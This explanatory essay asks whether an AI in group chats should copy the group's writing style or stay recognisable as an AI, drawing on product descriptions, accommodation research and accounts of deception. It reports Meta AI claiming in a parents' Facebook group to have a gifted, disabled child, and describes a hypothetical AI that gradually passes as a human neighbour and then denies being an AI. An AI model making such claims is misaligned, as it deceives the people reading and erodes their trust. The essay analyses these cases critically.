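# Should an AI in a Group Conversation Adopt the Group's Voice or Stay Recognisable as an AI?

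## How AI systems take part in group conversations

A group conversation is a written exchange that several people read and add to, such as a friends' text thread, a work channel in Slack or Microsoft Teams, a Discord server or a parents' Facebook group. AI systems have taken part in all of these. The AI systems are chatbots and agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to produce fluent text. A chatbot answers messages, and an agent can also take actions such as searching the web or sending a text for someone.

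A language model can write in almost any style on request, so somebody has to choose one. The AI could write the way the group does, including lower case and running jokes, or in a style that nobody would mistake for a member's. Whether to tell the members that they are reading an AI is a separate choice. How much either choice matters depends a good deal on how the AI joined the conversation, and there are four main ways.

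### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the group invites an assistant by name. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a product built on this idea. The pilot began on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later OpenAI started to open it to users worldwide. One person could invite up to twenty others by link, each of them had to accept, and everyone could see who was in the chat. OpenAI trained the model to follow the conversation and to reply or stay quiet depending on context. Members could type "ChatGPT" in a message to make sure they got a reply. The model could also react to messages with emoji.

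Members could give the assistant custom instructions for each group, including a tone or a personality, so it might settle disputes drily in one chat and make jokes in another. It did not draw on its memory of anyone's private conversations, so it could learn a group's style only from those instructions or from the group's own messages.

OpenAI is now closing group chats in ChatGPT. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group since 9 July 2026. Existing groups are read-only in the United Kingdom, and members elsewhere can keep posting for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. Microsoft is withdrawing the similar Group Chat from Copilot, with account updates that began on 18 August 2026 (*Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*). Both companies say they want a simpler product, and neither mentions how the AI wrote,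 so the closures are poor evidence for or against any particular voice. They may have more to do with demand. When OpenAI launched its pilot, Axios reported in *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one to one.

Microsoft has a second, more sociable assistant in GroupMe, its group messaging app. In May 2026, Microsoft's *What is Mico on GroupMe?* described Mico as an experimental feature that "adapts to the vibe of the group". (The animated Copilot character of the same name is a different product.) Mico does not wait for commands. It sees every message members post after it joins and may receive a few earlier ones. Nobody can mute it, but any member can tell it in ordinary words to talk less, and it will. GroupMe announces Mico with a system message when it joins, shows a one-time pop-up to anyone who opens the group for the first time, and lists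 Mico among the members. The ordinary Copilot assistant, also available in GroupMe, sees only the messages addressed to it.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, opened a shared assistant called Wabi to the public on 19 October 2026, according to *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (EconoTimes, 2026). People set up a conversation for an activity, invite others, and have Wabi make a calendar or help plan a trip. Groups have to move to Wabi to use it, whereas people can add the start-up Continua's bot to a chat they already have, by phone number or Discord user name, according to Axios.

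A facilitator is an AI with a set role in the conversation. A full facilitator would run a discussion, drawing out quiet members and putting options to a vote. The workspace agents that companies can now place in Slack have a narrower job. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that OpenAI's product team built to answer employees' questions in Slack channels without waiting for a request. It links the relevant documents and can file a ticket when it finds a new problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, the agent's creator chooses whether it answers relevant follow-up messages in a thread or speaks only when someone mentions it. The creator, who may not be in the channel, therefore decides how much the agent talks, whereas in GroupMe the members have some say over this.

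An agent can also write from the account of the group member it acts for, who is called its principal. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, summarise, draft and send messages through Apple's Messages app on a Mac, including in group chats. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explained in *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* that the user can approve each message or let ChatGPT send them automatically. Either way, the text arrives from the user's account. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reported that the person who installs the plugin must approve its access, while the other people in the conversations have no say. Paul Walsh, a security specialist she interviewed, complained that nobody he texted would ever learn of it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT reads messages only when the user asks for something that requires them. That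 addresses some of the worry about reading, but recipients may still not know whether the user or ChatGPT wrote a text.

An AI that writes from a member's account can still be recognisable as an AI. In *An AI Bot for Your RCS Group Chat* (2026), the blogger P.W. describes a bot for a chat among old friends, which mixed iPhones and Android phones and had no official way to add a bot. The bot posts from P.W.'s own number and puts a robot emoji before everything it writes. It reads what the friends have said since it last spoke, answers when a message starts with "bot", runs polls, and settles arguments by laying out each side and picking a winner. It therefore does some of a facilitator's work too, which shows that these arrangements can overlap. By contrast, Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, reported that users can reach their Dot, a personal agent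 from OpenAI, in Slack and Teams and, since October, by text message, but that the text thread is strictly between the user and the Dot.

In the remaining arrangement, undisclosed AI, an AI takes part and nobody tells the other members. This happens whenever the owner of the Messages plugin turns on automatic sending and doesn't tell the group. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that people do not always know whether a contact has let a chatbot into the conversation. In another form, the account has no real member behind it. Someone has instructed the AI to present a persona, which is a character with a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. This is easier on a forum of strangers than among friends. Good examples of undisclosed AI are hard to collect because the successful ones go undetected.

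### Label and voice

A label is any visible sign or statement that a participant is an AI. Mico's entry in the members list and P.W.'s robot emoji are both labels. Voice is how the participant writes: its vocabulary, formality, message length, emoji, timing and use of "I". A distinct voice stays different enough from the members' voices that they can tell which messages are the AI's. Label and voice are separate choices, although people often wrongly assume that an AI which sounds like the group must be hiding what it is and that one which sounds like a machine must be open about it.

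Suppose five friends are planning a Friday dinner in a group chat. They write in lower case and rarely finish a sentence, and one of them is vegetarian. An AI that has found a restaurant can suggest it under its own name, Dinner Bot (AI), or from the account of one of the friends, Dan, who doesn't tell the others that the AI wrote the message.

| | Distinct voice | The group's voice |
|---|---|---|
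| Label | Posted by Dinner Bot (AI): "Lotus Kitchen has a table for five at 7:30 on Friday. It offers a full vegetarian menu, and main courses cost about $18." | Posted by Dinner Bot (AI): "lotus kitchen fri 7:30? got a table for 5, loads of veggie stuff, mains like $18 🍜" |
| No label | Posted by Dan: "Lotus Kitchen has a table for five at 7:30 on Friday. It offers a full vegetarian menu, and main courses cost about $18." | Posted by Dan: "lotus kitchen fri 7:30? got a table for 5, loads of veggie stuff, mains like $18 🍜" |

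The columns differ only in wording and the rows only in sender. All four messages contain the same facts, but the friends would read them differently. In the upper row, they can see that the message came from an AI. In the lower right, they see a tip from Dan and may assume that he has eaten there or at least likes the look of the place. In the lower left, Dan sounds oddly like a brochure. Some friends will guess that an AI wrote the message, and others will think he copied it from the restaurant's website. A distinct voice without a label therefore identifies the AI only to readers who recognise the style.

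Microsoft lists Mico as a member and designed it to fit in, so it belongs in the upper right. ChatGPT's group chats began in the upper left because the assistant kept its usual manner, but a group could move them to the right by asking for a different tone. A text that the Messages plugin sends automatically goes in the lower row unless the owner tells the group it was automated. Its column depends on whether the owner asked for it to be in their own style.

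An AI makes a claim of lived experience when it says something that implies a human life, such as "went there with my sister last month, so good". The claim is false whether the AI adopts the group's voice or keeps its own, and labelling the AI does not make it true. *AI bots enter the group chat*, from Axios, recounted how an AI bot from Meta, the owner of Facebook, entered a private group for parents and posted about its experience of having a disabled child. The post was part of a test that Meta later scrapped. An AI can write informally without inventing experiences, so objecting to such claims is not in itself a reason to reject an informal style.

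### What a group adds

Much of what people know about talking to chatbots comes from one-to-one use, where the chatbot has only one person's style to match. In a group, one member might write in paragraphs, another reply with one word and a third send mostly GIFs, so an average of their styles would match none of them. The controls in current products do not solve this problem. ChatGPT's custom instructions applied to the group as a whole, and any member can make Mico talk less for everyone.

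People who join a group later are also unlikely to scroll back to the message that announced an AI. Microsoft addresses this with the pop-up and the members list, but the pop-up appears only once and people have to think to check the list. P.W.'s emoji is on each message, so it also reaches people who have just joined, and it would be visible in screenshots.

Anyone who opens ChatGPT alone has chosen to talk to an AI, but in a group, one member can make that choice for the rest. OpenAI's group chats reduced this problem because each person had to accept an invitation to a conversation inside ChatGPT. In GroupMe, anyone with permission to add members can add Mico. A member who dislikes this can leave or ask an admin to remove it, but cannot stay and keep their messages from it. Axios reported that many users find it awkward or annoying to deal with bots in front of other people. Some of that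 discomfort may fade as people get used to bots, but they still won't have a choice about whether one is added.

Finally, an AI's influence can pass from member to member, even when no AI is in the chat. David Petrou, Continua's founder, told Axios that friends who plan something together often relay what ChatGPT told each of them, and he compared the result to a duel between chatbots. The relay is harder to notice when an AI is in the chat. For example, Dinner Bot suggests Lotus Kitchen on Tuesday. On Wednesday one of the friends writes "what about lotus kitchen", and another, who skipped Tuesday's messages, agrees with her. Dinner Bot's message was accurately labelled, but the second friend saw the suggestion only under a human name.

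### The vocabulary of matching

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began to study accommodation, the way people adjust how they speak to the others in a conversation. Convergence means making one's style more like another person's, as when Dinner Bot stops using capital letters. Divergence means making it less similar or deliberately keeping it different, so an AI that keeps a distinct voice is diverging even if its style never changes. Over-accommodation means adjusting more than the listener wants, which the listener hears as mocking or patronising. The standard example is baby talk to an elderly person, and a chatbot that fills every line with a teenager's slang risks the same reaction.

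People often match one feature of a group's style while diverging from another, and an AI could likewise keep its messages as short as the group's without using its slang.

There are three main views about how an AI should write in a group conversation. One is that it should write the way the members do. Another is that it should always sound like an AI, so that people can tell which messages it wrote. The third is that it should match the group's style but be clearly labelled as an AI.

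## The case for adopting the group's voice

Two people who begin talking usually sound alike within seconds, according to the psychologist James Pennebaker in the University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010). They do it automatically, so members of a group may notice a participant that never adjusts. If Dinner Bot keeps sending complete sentences to five friends who write in fragments, each message interrupts the talk a little, and the friends may feel it's keeping its distance. On this view, a fixed voice isn't neutral, because an AI that uses one behaves like a person who is being cold or wants everyone to know they are an outsider.

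### Accommodation theory

Giles and his colleagues developed accommodation theory because they thought linguists were describing how speech varies between situations without explaining why. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) gives two main reasons why people converge, or shift towards their listener's style. One is to be liked. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants approval converges if the approval is worth the effort. The other is to be understood, since a familiar style is easier to follow. Early studies found that listeners judged converging speakers to be more competent, attractive, warm and cooperative.

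Listeners generally dislike divergence, even when the speaker has only kept to their usual style. This is the part of the theory that best supports adopting the group's voice.

However, listeners also respond to why they think a speaker has adopted a style. Gallois and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Simard, Taylor and Giles in which listeners liked convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, but not when they thought the situation had forced it. Listeners also forgave divergence more readily if they could blame the situation. Convergence makes matters worse if listeners think the speaker is mocking their accent.

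When Dinner Bot drops its capital letters, the friends may think that it is making an effort or that a company configured it to do so. The second explanation is closer to the truth, and the theory predicts that it will earn less goodwill. According to Gallois and colleagues, people also tend to attribute an outsider's convergence to circumstances and an outsider's divergence to ill will. If the friends see Dinner Bot as an outsider, it will gain less than a friend would by matching them and lose more by failing to. That still favours matching, though perhaps not by much.

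People sometimes speak differently from others on purpose, perhaps to show pride in their own group or to keep someone at a distance. A bilingual speaker may exaggerate a foreign accent so that listeners will excuse a breach of etiquette, and a therapist may say little so that the patient says more. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or professor and student, both sides expect to speak differently and are comfortable with it, which Gallois and colleagues call complementarity. Anyone who wants an AI to adopt the group's voice therefore has to show that its role is more like a friend's than a doctor's. That is plausible for Mico in GroupMe, but much less so for a Slack agent that answers product questions and files tickets.

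Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, extend the theory to AI. They expect accommodation to improve rapport and understanding when the speaker judges the amount well, and to damage them otherwise. They also ask who decides on the adjustment, since a system can adapt without telling anyone or let its users choose how it behaves. They cite work by Sundar and Marathe suggesting that people who know a lot about technology prefer to choose, while people who know less prefer the system to do it for them. A group of friends may well include both kinds of people. ChatGPT's group instructions left the choice to members, whereas Mico adapts by itself.

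### How researchers measure matching

To test these ideas, researchers measure how closely two people's styles match. The most common measure, the style matching score, uses only function words, the short words such as "the", "of", "I" and "not" that hold sentences together. English has only about 400 of them, but they make up more than half of everyday speech. People choose them without thinking and use them whatever the topic, so two people can match closely even if one is talking about football and the other about tax.

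For one category of function word, such as personal pronouns, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where a and b are the percentages of each person's words that fall in the category. The 0.0001 prevents a division by zero when neither person uses the category at all. Suppose that pronouns make up 12% of Dan's words and 8% of Dinner Bot's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20, or about 0.80. If both used 12%, it would be 1. Researchers repeat this for nine categories, including articles, prepositions and negations, and average the results.

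To measure style matching in a group, Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, compared each member with the pooled words of everyone else and then averaged across members. Pooling gives the most weight to whoever writes the most, so in a group with one very talkative member, an AI aiming for a high score would mostly copy that person.

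The score also leaves out most of what friends would notice about a message, including capital letters, emoji and message length. Dinner Bot's two messages about Lotus Kitchen don't sound alike, but they score about 0.84 with each other on articles, which are 2 of the 23 words in the formal version and 1 of the 16 in the casual one. Two messages are far too small a sample for a serious comparison, but even in longer conversations, a high score shows that people use similar grammar, which is only part of sharing a voice.

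### What matching goes with

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) looked for matching between pairs of people in three studies. In the first two, with 130 and 32 college students, pairs in private online chat rooms matched each other's function words, both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next. The third found matching in Watergate transcripts of President Nixon talking with three of his aides. But matching was unrelated to how participants or outside judges rated the quality of the conversation. This counts against the idea that an AI will make a chat more pleasant by matching its members.

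The researchers concluded that language matching reflects engagement rather than rapport. Pennebaker told Discover (*Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*) that the idea came to him when he heard a couple in a radio play use almost identical language while breaking up. On the Watergate tapes, matching was about as strong in hostile conversations as in friendly ones. People pay close attention to each other both when they are arguing and when they are getting on well.

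Gonzales and colleagues studied small groups, which makes their experiment more relevant to a group chat. They put 324 students, mostly strangers, into same-sex groups of four to six. Some groups met face to face and others used online chat from separate rooms. Each group spent ten minutes getting to know one another and then 25 minutes planning and working on 22 factual questions, using almanacs. Every member of the best group would win a $15 gift certificate. Afterwards the students answered eight questions about how much they liked their group, which the researchers used to measure cohesiveness.

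For each standard deviation of extra matching, group cohesiveness was 0.28 standard deviations higher (p = 0.04), and the researchers found no reliable difference between online and face-to-face groups. The effect is modest, and the whole statistical model, which also included the group's size, sex and medium, explained 17% of the variation in cohesiveness. Matching scores also varied very little, with an average of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Students who had just met already used function words at similar rates, so the study compared groups that matched closely with groups that matched slightly more closely. It therefore provides little evidence about an AI whose style is far from everyone else's.

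The results for performance were mixed. Face-to-face groups that matched more answered more questions correctly (0.58 standard deviations). In the online groups, the relationship was slightly negative (−0.18) and could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that switching between the almanac and the screen interfered with matching. That is possible, but the online groups are the ones that resemble a group chat, so this evidence gives a work team little reason to expect that it will get more done by letting an AI adopt its voice.

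Gonzales and colleagues also found that groups that said "we" more often were less cohesive, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that people say "we" when they are trying to hold together a group that isn't getting on. If so, an AI that keeps saying "we" may sound as if it is trying to force the group to bond.

### Who adjusts to whom

Some people adjust more than others. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) analysed 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices in the US Supreme Court. Because the style matching score cannot show which of two people is adjusting, the paper instead took the probability that a person's reply contains a type of function word when the previous message contained it, and subtracted the probability that any reply by that person contains it. If a lawyer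 uses words like "many" and "few" in 30% of all replies to a Justice, but in 34% of replies to remarks that contain such words, the lawyer's score for that category is four percentage points.

Lawyers adjusted their language more to Justices than Justices did to lawyers, and more to the Chief Justice than to the others. They also adjusted more to Justices who went on to vote against them than to those who voted for them, presumably because they most needed to win those Justices over. On Wikipedia, editors adjusted more to administrators than to ordinary editors. Administrators are elected by the community and can delete pages and block other editors.

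Administrators adjusted more than ordinary editors did, which seemed to contradict this pattern, but they had already done so before their election. After the election, the winners adjusted less and the losing candidates adjusted more. The winners had also adjusted more than the losers during the discussions of their candidacies. This is what one would expect if communities prefer people who pick up their way of talking, though it doesn't prove that matching won anyone votes.

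An AI assistant serves the group, so it has a low-status role and, by human standards, should do most of the adjusting. An AI that never adjusts behaves more like a Justice than a lawyer. This is one of the better arguments for adopting the group's voice, but it calls for some caution. First, readers don't consciously notice these effects, which only appear when a computer counts words across thousands of exchanges, so it is unclear how much members would mind if they were missing. Second, the lawyers adjusted most when they were trying to persuade someone who disagreed with them, and members might not want an AI to do the same.

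### Language models already converge

An AI can pick up some of a group's style without setting out to copy it. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took existing two-person conversations and had language models write one speaker's replies from the sixth turn onwards, so that they could compare each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point. They tested sixteen models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each of three collections of English dialogue: everyday conversations for language learners, film scripts and radio interviews.

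The models' replies clearly converged toward the previous turn. They were closer to it in length than random lines from the same collection were in 39 of the 48 combinations, reused more of its words in 41 and repeated more of its names in all 48. The models often converged more than people did, matching length more closely than the original speakers in 30 combinations and reusing more words in 38.

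Some of the apparent excess is probably an artefact of the measurement. For example, one large model used words like "some" and "many" less often than the original speakers did, whether or not the line it was answering contained one. Most lines in the collection contained no such words, so the model could appear to match them closely just because it used fewer. But that can't explain why the models also reused so many of the other speaker's words.

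Half of the models had received instruction tuning, the further training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. These models generally converged less than the others, although they repeated names more than people did. Larger models also converged slightly less, but that difference was not statistically significant. Blevins and colleagues think the convergence comes from the models' original training rather than from a desire to be liked, as it might in a person. That training uses complete documents, often by a single author, which teaches a model to continue a text in the style in which it began.

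They also found that a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it replaced more than the other speaker's. An agent that writes from Dan's account may therefore drift towards Dan's style in particular, even if nobody asks it to.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used the same kind of measure as Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues to see how much each side adjusted to the other in real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogue and one from a technical support channel.

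| Who is adjusting | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users (English) | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT (English) | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogue | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical support | 0.020 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT adjusted its function words about twice as much as its users did, and its nouns about three times as much. Its noun score of 0.442 means that when a user had just used a common noun, ChatGPT was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it too. This is probably partly because ChatGPT writes long answers to questions, and an answer about restaurants has to mention restaurants. But ChatGPT adjusted more than its users did in all eight languages, for function words as well as nouns.

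The users' scores may matter more for a group. People adjusted to ChatGPT about as much as people adjust to each other. If the same happens in a group chat, members will start to pick up the words of an AI with a distinct voice, and the group's own voice will change. A group that cares about its way of talking might then prefer an AI that copies it. This is still speculation, since all of these conversations were one to one.

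Some models also appear to converge much less than others. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. For eight types of function word, they checked whether each speaker's rate was closer to the partner's usual rate than to the speaker's own. Four openly available models moved towards the partner on six or seven of the eight types. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did so on about four, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenAI heavily trains its models to be helpful, neutral assistants. None of the six models clearly showed the human pattern, in which people with lower status adjust more. Lower-status characters did adjust slightly more in most cases, but the differences were not significant.

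Developers therefore have to design a distinct voice. They do some of this when they train a model to be an assistant, which is why so many chatbots sound alike. But the model will still tend to pick up words and habits from the conversation, and developers who want its voice to stay distinct through months of a busy group chat will have to counter that tendency. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and current ones may be easier or harder to keep distinct.

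### Does the human evidence apply to an AI?

The main objection to this case is that most of the human evidence is correlational and comes from people who belonged to the group. Gonzales and colleagues say they cannot tell whether matching made their groups more cohesive or cohesive groups matched more. The dissertation *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises another possibility, that people may already have similar styles when they meet and like each other for reasons connected with that similarity. They would then score highly on style matching without either of them adjusting. An AI that copied their style would also score highly, but it would lack whatever produced the liking.

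Some of the evidence doesn't have this weakness. Gonzales and colleagues point to earlier studies in which more mimicry led to more rapport, and the 1976 experiment on listeners' reactions also supports a causal effect in some circumstances. But *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* (Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles, 2025) found that researchers have measured the theory's main concepts inconsistently. This makes it hard to combine fifty years of results into an estimate of how much matching helps.

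The problem of membership is harder to answer. The students in the group experiment were strangers, so matching and liking can evidently go together without much shared history. But they were all people, all students and all trying to win the same prize, and an AI has much less in common with the other members of a chat. Gallois and colleagues warn that people with a strong sense of who belongs may react badly when an outsider's convergence seems to cross a boundary. Old friends probably have that sense. They may not mind short messages from Dinner Bot but object when it uses a nickname that comes from ten years of friendship.

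The objection applies less to the other reason for converging, which is to be understood. A four-word question is easier to answer on a phone than a paragraph, regardless of who wrote it or whether the reader likes them. Being understood is a good reason for an AI to match a group's message length and level of formality, but a much weaker reason to copy its slang or jokes, which do little to make a restaurant suggestion clearer.

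## The case for an AI that always sounds like an AI

The best reason to give an AI a distinct voice is that people can recognise it from the wording of each message they read. They often skip the name above a message, and an announcement that an AI has joined the group chat soon scrolls out of sight. If Dinner Bot always writes in a way that none of the five friends would, even someone who joined the chat this morning can tell which messages are from the AI. The wording can also show that a suggestion came from an AI after a member copies it into another chat without the sender's name.

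P.W.'s robot emoji also comes with every message, so it does much of this more simply. But anyone who copies a message can delete the emoji with one keystroke, while removing the voice would mean rewriting the message. Experiments are needed to find out how long members keep a label in mind, but a distinct voice at least doesn't depend on their remembering one.

### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument against AI that passes for human. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces its main passages. Dennett called such systems "counterfeit people". Counterfeit money harms more than the people who accept it, because everyone else has to start checking their change. Dennett likewise expected enormous damage to human trust, even if people learned reliable ways to expose the fakes.

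He also argued that counterfeit people threaten democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. He thought that whoever controls convincing counterfeits could distract, frighten and tempt voters until their consent meant little. He therefore wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along.

The argument about trust also applies to small groups, although a text that a friend didn't write is no threat to democracy. *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes the BBC's Tom Chatfield as saying that convincing fakes endanger the way people collectively assess one another's claims and experiences. Friends make these assessments when one of them recommends a restaurant and the others consider whether she has eaten there and whether they share her taste. If agents may have written some of the messages, the friends first have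 to wonder who wrote each one, even when a friend typed every word herself.

Some philosophers who discussed the essay at Daily Nous thought it clashed with Dennett's earlier work. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps to predict what it will do. One commenter asked how he could then object to people who find it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Others replied that Dennett could accept that an advanced AI has beliefs and still want to forbid it to pose as a human. They seem right, since the friends could reasonably object to an AI that posed as Dan even if it were just as thoughtful as Dan.

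However, Dennett proposed a watermark rather than a distinct voice. It was modelled on the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes from copying. Phones and computers would detect it and interrupt a fake with a warning, and he wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it. Since the device's warning would label the AI, the AI could write exactly as the group does and still satisfy him.

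The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who revived the argument this year, would restrict the voice as well. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), he calls for a ban on presenting machine output as human and says chatbots should not use the first person at all. One of his readers suggests telling chatbots now to refer to themselves by name. "Dinner Bot found a table" is only one word longer than "I found a table", and nobody would mistake it for a message from Dan.

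### A robotic voice

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI pass its speech through a ring modulator, which multiplies the sound by a steady low tone. A 30 Hz tone splits the part of a voice at 200 Hz into parts at 170 and 230 Hz, and the listener hears a metallic buzz. They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a minimum strength of about 20%, so that the effect is always audible. They demonstrated it at 25% and 40% on an AI-generated podcast about their article, using a 50-line program written by Anthropic's Claude.

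They doubt that a label would be enough because AI speech comes in so many forms. A good marker has to work in any language and culture, even in a one-second clip, without limiting what the AI can say. They argue that a ring modulator meets these requirements and leaves the speech easy to understand. People already associate the sound with robots because producers used ring modulators for decades to make actors sound mechanical, most famously as the Daleks in Doctor Who.

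Doing the same thing in writing is hard. A ring modulator leaves the words unchanged, but a text message has little except words to change. An app could show AI messages in a special colour, but that would be a label, and it would usually disappear when someone copied the text. To sound robotic in writing, an AI has to change its wording, which may make its messages longer, more formal and slower to read on a phone.

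The Daleks' voice is more closely associated with robots than any style of writing is. Many people recognise a chatbot's polished paragraphs, but brochures and cover letters read much the same way. Blevins also found that people who talk to ChatGPT pick up some of its words, so a chatbot's style may become less distinctive as more people use chatbots.

Companies would therefore have to agree on a convention for a robotic voice in writing, and readers would have to learn it. The AI might always use its name instead of "I", write in complete sentences and say where each fact came from. Schneier and Raghavan expect listeners to quickly learn to recognise the buzz they propose adding to AI voices, and readers might do the same with a written convention if most products followed it. If each company invented its own, group members would have to learn a new convention for each company's AI.

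### Microsoft's principles for agents at work

*When AI joins the team*, by Microsoft's AI Futures & Insights group, draws on user studies to give advice on the wording, names and icons of workplace agents. It sets out three principles: agents should be clearly different from humans, serve their users' goals, and resist bias. The first is the most relevant to voice. The researchers found that people notice an agent's name before any other visual cue, and that human-like or vague names such as "Alex" or "Mentor" can make them think they are dealing with a person. They recommend names that describe a function or include "AI".

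They also tell designers to avoid simulated emotion, such as "I'm proud of you", and implied lived experience, such as "I've seen this happen before". According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots so far have no feelings for anyone, so they cannot sincerely mean the first remark. The second is easier to overlook because colleagues say it all the time, but it implies years on the job, which leads people to give more weight to the advice that follows.

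Microsoft's reasons are mostly practical. It says human names and conversational tones can inflate trust, so that users overlook mistakes or expect social judgement that most systems lack. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the name and how much from the tone.

The same advice does not recommend a uniform robotic voice. Microsoft wants agents to use their users' terms when that helps with the task, allows more personality in coaching and creative roles, and recommends letting users adjust the tone or choose a neutral mode. The advice also applies only to work. Mico, Microsoft's assistant in GroupMe, has a name that doesn't indicate it is an AI, and it adapts to each group it is in.

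### Can style alone deceive?

People who dislike human-sounding AI often call it deceptive. The criticism is easy to accept when the AI says something false, but all of Dinner Bot's messages about Lotus Kitchen were true.

An AI's style can deceive people even when everything it states is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. Writing in lower case doesn't state anything, so it can't be a lie. But the traditional definition of deceiving someone is intentionally causing them to believe something you know or believe to be false, and you can do that without stating anything. An impostor can deceive people by wearing a police uniform, and someone who tells the truth in a fake accent can deceive listeners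 about where they come from. In a text chat, slang and punctuation can mislead readers about who is writing in much the same way as an accent.

This definition of deception also requires an intention. It is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything, but the person who told it how to write presumably had a reason. Dan isn't deceiving anyone if he asks the chatbot to write in his style because he likes short messages, but he is if he asks so that his friends will think he is typing, and they do think so.

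Many philosophers also count it as deception to keep someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. In the group chat, the friends already assume that Dan writes the texts from his account. Some of them would start to wonder if a message read like a brochure, so an AI that writes in Dan's style keeps them in that false belief.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan give a wider account of deception, which includes unintended deception and allowing someone to go on believing something false. Charles Fried and the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius give narrower accounts, which cover only lying and so require a false statement. Fried describes a lie as a breach of trust, because a person who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. Grotius holds that a lie violates the listener's right to judge for themselves, which the listener can give up by consenting.

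### From short messages to a false denial

An AI on a neighbourhood food forum could come to seem more human in five steps. In the first, it only keeps its messages as short as everyone else's. Short messages are weak evidence that a member is human, since plenty of bots write them too. If members take the AI for a person at this stage, the human name on its account is probably the main reason.

Then the AI borrows local slang. People usually learn slang by spending time with those who use it, so members now have more reason to believe, falsely, that the AI is a neighbour. None of the four accounts distinguishes this step from the previous one, but it makes the deception more likely to succeed.

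Next, the AI says "we". The word is harmless in "we should probably book ahead", as it is when a nurse asks how we are feeling today. "We all go there after the match" is different, because the AI has never been to a match. The AI then claims lived experience outright, as in "took my sister last month, so good". Finally, it denies being an AI when someone asks. This does further damage, because asking is the obvious way for a suspicious member to find out.

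The accounts find fault at different points, and a label changes the answer for only some of them.

| Account | Earliest step at fault with no label | Earliest step at fault with a label everyone has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition | Message length, if someone chose it to hide the AI | A false "we", if someone meant members to believe it and they do |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Message length, whatever the reason for it | A false "we", if members believe it |
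| Fried | A false "we" meant to be believed | The same |
| Grotius | A false "we" meant to be believed, unless members have agreed to be told such things | The same |

The case against matching a group's style is therefore strongest when nobody has labelled the AI. Once members know they are reading an AI's messages, these accounts give no reason to avoid short messages or slang in themselves. Their objections are to false statements, which an AI can make in any voice. This seriously weakens the argument for a distinct voice based on honesty alone, although such a voice still helps when some members have missed the label.

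Suppose Dan tells one friend, Priya, that an agent writes some of his texts, but doesn't tell the other three. Priya isn't deceived, but the others may be, even by messages addressed to her, because on the traditional definition you can deceive people who are only listening in. If Grotius is right about consent, Priya's consent covers only her. If she replies "great find dan" as though he had written the message, she is helping to deceive the others, and on Chisholm and Feehan's account she may be deceiving them even if she says nothing.

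A group can get into a similar position by accident when people join after the message that introduced Dinner Bot. No one meant to mislead these newcomers, so on the traditional definition no one has deceived them, but they know less than everyone else about whose advice they are reading. A distinct voice would help them most, if they recognised it as an AI's.

### The parents' group

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group with tens of thousands of members asked about New York City's programmes for gifted children, hoping to hear from anyone whose child was both academically advanced and disabled. *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (404 Media, 2024) reported that the top-ranked reply came from Meta AI. The chatbot claimed to have such a child, praised the staff at the Anderson School, and said it had heard mixed reviews of another set of programmes.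 It eventually apologised and said it had no personal experiences or children.

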